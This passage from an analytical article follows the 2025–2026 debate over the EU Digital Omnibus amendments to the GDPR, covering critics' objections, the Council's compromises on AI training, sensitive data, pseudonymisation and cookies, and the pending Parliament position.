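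The balancing test and the duty to minimise data would protect the grandmother whether or not she objected. But the unconditional right to object means little if hardly anyone can use it, and this practical problem weakens the part of Article 88c that best supports McGrath's claim to have preserved people's protection. CERRE also expects few people to use the right, but for a different reason, since research on behaviour suggests that most will not go to the trouble of opting out. According to Moerel, the CNIL once suggested an opt-out database for scraping, then dropped the idea from its guidance.

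CERRE gives the article its most favourable review among these critics, but its conclusions are inconsistent. In the summary of its report, it counts Article 88c as one of three "genuine gains" and says it removes significant legal uncertainty. In the detailed analysis, it concludes that the article "contributes only marginally to legal certainty". CERRE's evidence fits the second judgment better. Besides the risk of national consent rules, CERRE notes that EU digital law does not define "operation" of an AI system and that the article covers only the controller's interests, whereas the ordinary rule also covers those of third parties. This narrower coverage might leave a developer worse off than under existing law.

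CERRE also criticises the unconditional right to object, which the GDPR otherwise reserves for direct marketing. It thinks AI developers should be able to continue processing the data if they show compelling reasons. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were among the members that gave the project support or input, though CERRE says they are not responsible for the contents. Its criticism is nearly the opposite of EDRi's, but both doubt that the article would settle much.

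### Sensitive data and cookies

The authorities were more receptive to the proposed exception for sensitive data left in AI systems. They welcomed its aim and accepted that developers cannot always keep such data out. But they wanted the article itself to make clear that the exception is limited to "incidental and residual" processing, a limit that appears only in a recital. Developers would also have to document their efforts to remove the data and apply safeguards throughout the life of the system.

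EDRi opposes the exception. If it is adopted anyway, EDRi would let sensitive data stay only if removal is technically impossible, a much stricter test than the Commission's "disproportionate effort". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, acknowledged that the exception was not a blanket permission, but objected that it might allow AI systems to process sensitive data while other systems that pose equal or lower risks could not.

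Moerel raised a problem that neither the Commission's wording nor EDRi's would solve. A useful language model has to be able to state that the Pope is Catholic and that King Charles has had cancer. Facts about religion and health are sensitive data, and developers leave these ones in on purpose. They are hardly residual, so the exception for residual data would not cover them. A developer would need another exception, such as the one for data that people have manifestly made public.

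CERRE sees a partial precedent for the exception in a 2019 judgment about Google. The Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within the limits of what it does and can control, typically when somebody asks it to remove a link. McGrath can argue by analogy that the court will adapt the ban to technologies that collect data indiscriminately, but the judgment doesn't show that the court would treat model training the same way.

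The cookie amendments won the most support. The EDPB and EDPS "strongly support" the aim of reducing banners and consent fatigue, including through automatic browser signals. They welcomed the limited new exceptions to consent and suggested another for contextual advertising, which depends on the page a person is reading rather than their past behaviour. However, they had reservations about applying separate regimes to personal and non-personal data on the same device. EDRi wants all these rules to stay in the ePrivacy framework. CERRE doubts that browser signals would make people's choices better informed, and warns that the signals could cut the advertising income of free websites and lead to more paywalls.

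The authorities and the privacy groups disagreed on other amendments too. The EDPB and EDPS supported requiring only high-risk data breaches to be reported, and allowing more time to report them. They thought this would not affect people's protection, but EDRi expects it to weaken oversight. The authorities also supported a common definition of scientific research, which EDRi fears commercial AI developers would use to justify reusing data more freely.

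Privacy groups and data protection authorities both opposed the new limit on access requests made for purposes other than data protection. PPC Land reports that the authorities cited an October 2023 Court of Justice ruling that people may ask for their data for other purposes and need not give a reason. noyb warned that the amendment could exclude requests for journalism, research or legal claims. The authorities proposed a test of abusive intention instead. The Commission's wording seems to depart from the case law and would take away a right people can use today.

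### Procedure, and the complaint that the package does too little

Critics also objected to how the Commission had prepared the amendments. Its September 2025 call for evidence on the Omnibus did not mention amending the GDPR. According to King & Spalding, EU services then had around five working days to review the draft. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026) reports that the EDPB and EDPS regretted the lack of a full impact assessment and thought the Commission had not adequately considered the possible harm to fundamental rights. EDRi wanted the Commission to leave the definition of personal data unchanged. It also wanted changes such as Article 88c to be proposed, if at all, only through a full legislative process that included an assessment of their effect on rights.

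The Commission answered that it had proposed "a set of technical amendments" chosen to bring quick relief to businesses, public administrations and citizens. It could also point to the July 2025 stakeholder meeting on the GDPR. The answer is reasonable for a common template for reporting data breaches. But for the definition of personal data, it assumes what is in dispute, namely that the amendment changes nothing of substance and so needs no assessment of its effects. A consultation with selected stakeholders cannot replace an estimate of how many datasets would leave the GDPR's scope and who would be worse off.

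Industry complained that the Commission had been too timid. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, welcomed the Omnibus in November 2025 but called for a more ambitious review of the EU's digital rules. The conditions attached to Article 88c help explain this complaint, since they leave developers less freedom than either side's slogans suggest.

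Small companies may gain the least from the changes. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations found that the GDPR proposals add vague terms, exceptions and assessments instead of simplifying the law. noyb argued that the changes would mainly benefit large American technology companies and law firms. CERRE, despite its links to some of those companies, also found that several measures could strengthen large incumbents, which can afford the lawyers and engineers needed to carry out the assessments.

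## The proposal in the Council and the Parliament

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, but the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states vote, must both agree before it becomes law. Each first settles its own position, and the two then negotiate a common text with the Commission in talks known as trilogues. McGrath spent 2026 defending the GDPR amendments to both institutions, and his first serious setback came from the Council.

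The separate Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change the GDPR, moved much faster. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), the member states' ambassadors confirmed a deal with Parliament on 13 May. Parliament adopted it in June, and Cornelißen notes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the postponed AI Act deadlines have been in force since July.

### The hearing of January 2026

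Two parliamentary committees handle the GDPR amendments, one for civil liberties (LIBE) and one for industry (ITRE). Each has a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's position. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, is the rapporteur for LIBE. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, is co-rapporteur for ITRE.

The civil liberties committee questioned Commission officials about both omnibus proposals on 26 January. Andrews (2026), in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, reports that much of the questioning was about American influence. Michael McNamara, an Irish member and a lead negotiator on the AI Act amendments, said many of the changes mirrored requests from large American technology companies. He asked whether EU laws would now stand only until "powerful lobby groups" or powerful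 foreign states objected to them. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish member, wanted the Commission to produce communications proving that the idea had come from within.

Renate Nikolay, deputy head of the Commission's digital department, replied that the Commission had consulted for months and had listened to European businesses. She cited Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness and said the GDPR's history showed the dangers of a fragmented approach. McGrath had given much the same account of the consultation in November. The Commission would answer López Aguilar better by publishing the record he asked for than by repeating that account.

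Kaljurand objected to letting AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. She said this implied that AI needed fewer safeguards than other processing, and that the GDPR's technological neutrality would "no longer exist". Ana Gallego Torres, who heads the Commission's justice department under McGrath, answered that developers would still have to meet the requirements for legitimate interest. She said developing and operating AI was a context in which a company could justify a legitimate interest, not "in itself a legitimate interest".

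Her answer did not really address Kaljurand's objection that AI would get an exception no other technology had. It better addresses EDRi's fear that Article 88c would create a presumption in favour of AI training, because McGrath's own department publicly denied that it would. A court would give an official's remark at a hearing far less weight than a sentence in the law, though.

### The Council's compromises and McGrath's complaint

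The Council presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it drafts the compromises. Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026. It circulated its first text on the GDPR, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February, nine days after the EDPB and EDPS published their joint opinion. The text deleted the new definition of personal data and the Commission's powers over pseudonymised data in Article 41a. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it also deleted the new definition of scientific research and the changes to the rules on automated decisions.

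Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* said the compromise "removes all substance" from the Commission's proposal. It also reported that Cyprus had issued a working paper beforehand to reassure governments that feared a broad reopening of the GDPR. McGrath had been denying such a reopening since November, but he had evidently not convinced every government.

Article 88c took longer. The presidency first asked the governments for their views on it and on the exception for sensitive data in AI systems. Latvia, in its written reply in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), made the same point as Kaljurand about technological neutrality and warned of legal fragmentation. EDRi welcomed the deletions as "a step back from the brink" in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 17 March, but still feared that an article on legitimate interest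 for AI would make large-scale reuse of data seem acceptable by default. It thought rejecting the whole package would be safest.

In a second compromise on 15 April, the governments explicitly opposed Article 88c, the rule on AI training. The Council had now rejected both that rule and the new definition. Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but Article 88c was back by the autumn.

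McGrath's public case changed little. At an event in San Francisco that spring, he said the Commission wanted "targeted and proportionate" changes. *European Commissioner McGrath discusses digital simplification, upcoming Digital Fairness Act proposal* (LaCasse, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main issue stakeholders had raised was consistent application of the GDPR, because 27 national authorities apply it. The complaint is valid, but it is an odd argument for changing the definition of personal data, because the same authorities would interpret the new definition. It better supports some of the lesser amendments.

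He mentioned one of those in Dublin on 14 May, when he gave the keynote address at a privacy conference. Companies must assess the risks of certain kinds of processing in advance, and the Omnibus would replace 27 national lists of those kinds with a single EU list. Dresner (2026), in *The EU Digital Regulation Omnibus is central to the EU’s competitive framework*, reports four other examples of what the proposals would deliver:

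- the reporting of data breaches to authorities only where the risk is high;
- a common definition of scientific research;
- an implementing act on pseudonymisation;
- a definition of personal data "building upon the case-law" of the Court of Justice.

The Council's February text had deleted the last three. McGrath was thus presenting as benefits of the reform several provisions that the governments had already rejected, though he was entitled to keep defending the Commission's proposal. According to Dresner, his department was pressing the case with both Parliament and the Council. None of the five examples concerned AI training. Dresner summed up the message as simplification, "not dilution nor deregulation", and McGrath said the framework would maintain "the high standard of rights protection".

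By the end of May the Council was working on a substitute for Article 41a. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a third compromise, under which the EDPB would publish an opinion on pseudonymisation. A Council of the EU paper explains a related draft article that would have moved parts of the GDPR's recitals, including the factors that decide whether someone is identifiable, into the binding text and required the EDPB to issue the opinion. This dealt with the authorities' objection that the Commission should not decide how far data protection law reaches.

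Supporters of the Commission's version were unimpressed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that what remained of the reforms had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, while the EDPB's mandate had grown. Businesses have some reason to worry about this, given their earlier complaints about official guidance.

McGrath publicly criticised EU governments at a meeting of ministers in Luxembourg on 16 June. Paulic (2026), in *Michael McGrath criticises EU27’s lack of ambition on simplification*, reports that he was "concerned" that governments were moving away from their aim of strengthening competitiveness. He said their choices on several omnibus packages reduced the Commission's initial ambitions. His examples included the loss of a single EU entry point for reporting security incidents, and he blamed the member states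 for weakening the GDPR amendments.

This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the amendments codify existing law. If the new definition only restated *EDPS v SRB*, companies would lose only a convenient summary if it were deleted, and he would have had little reason to lament the loss of ambition in front of 27 governments.

### More than 1,000 amendments in Parliament

Members of Parliament tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

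On 12 October noyb published a grading of all the amendments. As noyb's *Ranking* (2026) explains, it judged whether each would increase or reduce privacy, and also whether it would simplify the law. A group's privacy score is the number of amendments that noyb thought would strengthen privacy minus the number it thought would weaken it. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, on a website noyb built for the purpose, gives these results:

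| Group | Weakening | Strengthening | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA | 8 | 25 | +17 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 25 | 37 | +12 |
| The Left | 12 | 24 | +12 |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Members without a group | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 49 | 24 | −25 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 89 | 25 | −64 |
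| European People's Party | 248 | 24 | −224 |

Axel Voss, a German EPP member, received the lowest individual score, −67. Schrems said almost every member claims to uphold people's rights "but many do the exact opposite".

noyb is a campaigner that opposes the package, and it applied its own criteria. The website calls members with negative scores "privacy offenders", a label they would no doubt reject. It also marks members down for lowering "current or proposed protections", so a member could lose points by opposing a new safeguard even if existing law stayed exactly as it is. And every amendment counts the same, whether it rewrites the definition of personal data or adjusts a deadline.

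The EPP is the largest group and tabled the most amendments, which inflates its total but does not explain the result. Of the EPP amendments that noyb rated as either strengthening or weakening the GDPR, 91% were weakening, compared with 78% for the Conservatives and half for Renew. The figures indicate fairly well which groups want to loosen the GDPR, but not how much the law would change if they succeeded.

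Renew's members were also divided, despite the group's score of zero. Some scored well, and five of the ten members whom noyb credits with the most resistance to the Commission's proposals are from Renew.

### The Council's position of October 2026

Ireland took over the Council presidency on 1 July. By September a leaked Irish draft had revived the article on AI training, and noyb's *KI* (2026) accused the presidency of planning the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it, and agreed on a revised text on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main addition was stronger protection for trade secrets, one of Germany's conditions.

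According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany voted against the position anyway, together with Austria and Estonia. Government sources told Rudl that Germany had wanted, among other things, an impact assessment beforehand. Critics had also faulted the Commission for not doing one. noyb wrote that the AI provision passed "with the support of Germany". Germany may have supported that provision while voting against the position, since its reported objections did not concern AI training.

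The 179-page text differs from the Commission's proposal on each of the points that had caused most argument:

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Adds three sentences to Article 4(1). | Leaves Article 4(1) unchanged. |
| Pseudonymised data | The Commission specifies when they cease to be personal for certain entities (Article 41a). | A new Article 25a sets the rule, and the EDPB explains how to apply it. |
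| AI training | Legitimate interest, with an unconditional right to object (Article 88c). | Legitimate interest, with the ordinary right to object (Article 88bis). |
| Sensitive data left in AI systems | May stay if removal would take disproportionate effort. | May stay only if removal is technically impossible. |
| Cookies | Rules move to the GDPR. Sites must obey browser signals and wait six months after a refusal before asking again. | Rules stay in the ePrivacy Directive. There is no duty to obey browser signals, and the wait is four months. |

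**Personal data.** The first row makes the Council look more conservative than it was. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that governments had opposed the new definition since February and "held firm". But Cornelißen explains that Article 25a brings back part of what the Commission wanted. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind the data. If that party passed the data to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again. A firm that processes data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR.

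This would settle the dispute over the supermarket records. The developer could train on them outside the GDPR, but would fall under it again if it sold them to the broker. The Council has thus included the half of *EDPS v SRB* that the authorities accused the Commission of omitting. It has also answered a question about processors that the judges left open, choosing the stricter of the two answers Chiara had described. The Council's text carries out McGrath's idea of putting the case law into the GDPR better than the Commission's own draft did. Article 25a is also narrower, because it covers only pseudonymised data, whereas the Commission's three sentences would have applied to any information.

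On AI training, the Council ended up close to the Commission's position, six months after rejecting the idea. Cornelißen points out that Article 88bis refers to legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), so the balancing test remains. noyb's *AI* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says that the article would automatically make processing personal data "in the context of AI" lawful.

noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and to the general duty in Article 24 to take technical and organisational measures, and both would apply without any reference. The Commission's unconditional right to object is gone. Whatever its limits against web scraping, users of a social network that trains on their posts could have exercised it easily. In removing it, the governments also took away the best evidence for McGrath's assurance that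 protection would not fall.

The Council moved closer to the critics' position on sensitive data. Its version allows such data in training data only if they are incidental and residual, and developers may not collect them on purpose. The EDPB and EDPS had asked for that limit in the article itself. A developer that finds sensitive data must delete them unless this is technically impossible, which is the test EDRi had proposed as a fallback. The duties the Commission proposed for data left in place would still apply. Moerel's objection about facts such as the Pope's religion, which developers leave in on purpose, would also still apply.

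**Cookies.** The Council deleted Articles 88a and 88b. Websites would not need consent for six purposes, including anonymously measuring their own audience and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page being viewed. People could refuse everything else with one click, but they would have to do so on each site because browsers could no longer refuse for them. Germany and France had warned that the Commission's plan could harm the European economy, according to Rudl. Germany thought a three-month wait was enough. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the subject by the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported in June that the Council wanted to delete the browser rule after intensive lobbying.

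McGrath had cited the cookie changes as evidence that the reform would help ordinary users as well as companies. The browser signal was the most useful of these changes and, according to Rudl, the only part of the package that civil society had received well. Because the remaining rules would be in a directive, each member state would have 24 months to put them into national law.

Some of the Commission's amendments were kept largely unchanged, including the higher threshold and longer deadline for reporting data breaches. But companies would report breaches through national entry points instead of the single EU entry point, whose loss McGrath had complained about in June. Companies could also more easily refuse people's requests for their data if the requests were unfounded or excessive.

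Irish ministers defended the result with arguments McGrath might have made. Helen McEntee, the foreign minister, said it would streamline the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

### Waiting for Parliament

At a congress of privacy professionals in Brussels in November 2026, Duball reports, McGrath again cited the case law and the EDPB's opinions, and added that the GDPR had to take account of "the rapid march of digitalization" since its adoption ten years earlier. He said the Commission had tried to "put our best foot forward" on the definition of personal data, pseudonymisation and record-keeping. He sounded more like a negotiator describing an opening offer than he had in June, when he complained. His point about digitalisation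 also differs from his appeal to case law and opinions, because new technology is a reason to change the law rather than restate it.

Trilogues have not begun, because Parliament still has no position. McGrath hoped it would adopt one in the first quarter of 2027, and press reports in October had suggested February. At the same congress, Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's parliamentary office, said he expected negotiations within Parliament to continue beyond February.

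They may take even longer. On 7 December the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise wrote that Parliament's negotiations had been paused because of disagreements inside the EPP. The confederation, a business lobby that wants the simplification to go further, is the only source for this claim. If it is right, noyb's table makes the EPP look more united than it is, and the delay comes from the group whose amendments would loosen the GDPR most.

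The Council said in October that the Irish presidency would lead the trilogues. Ireland's term ends on 31 December, so Lithuania will lead them when it takes over the presidency in January.
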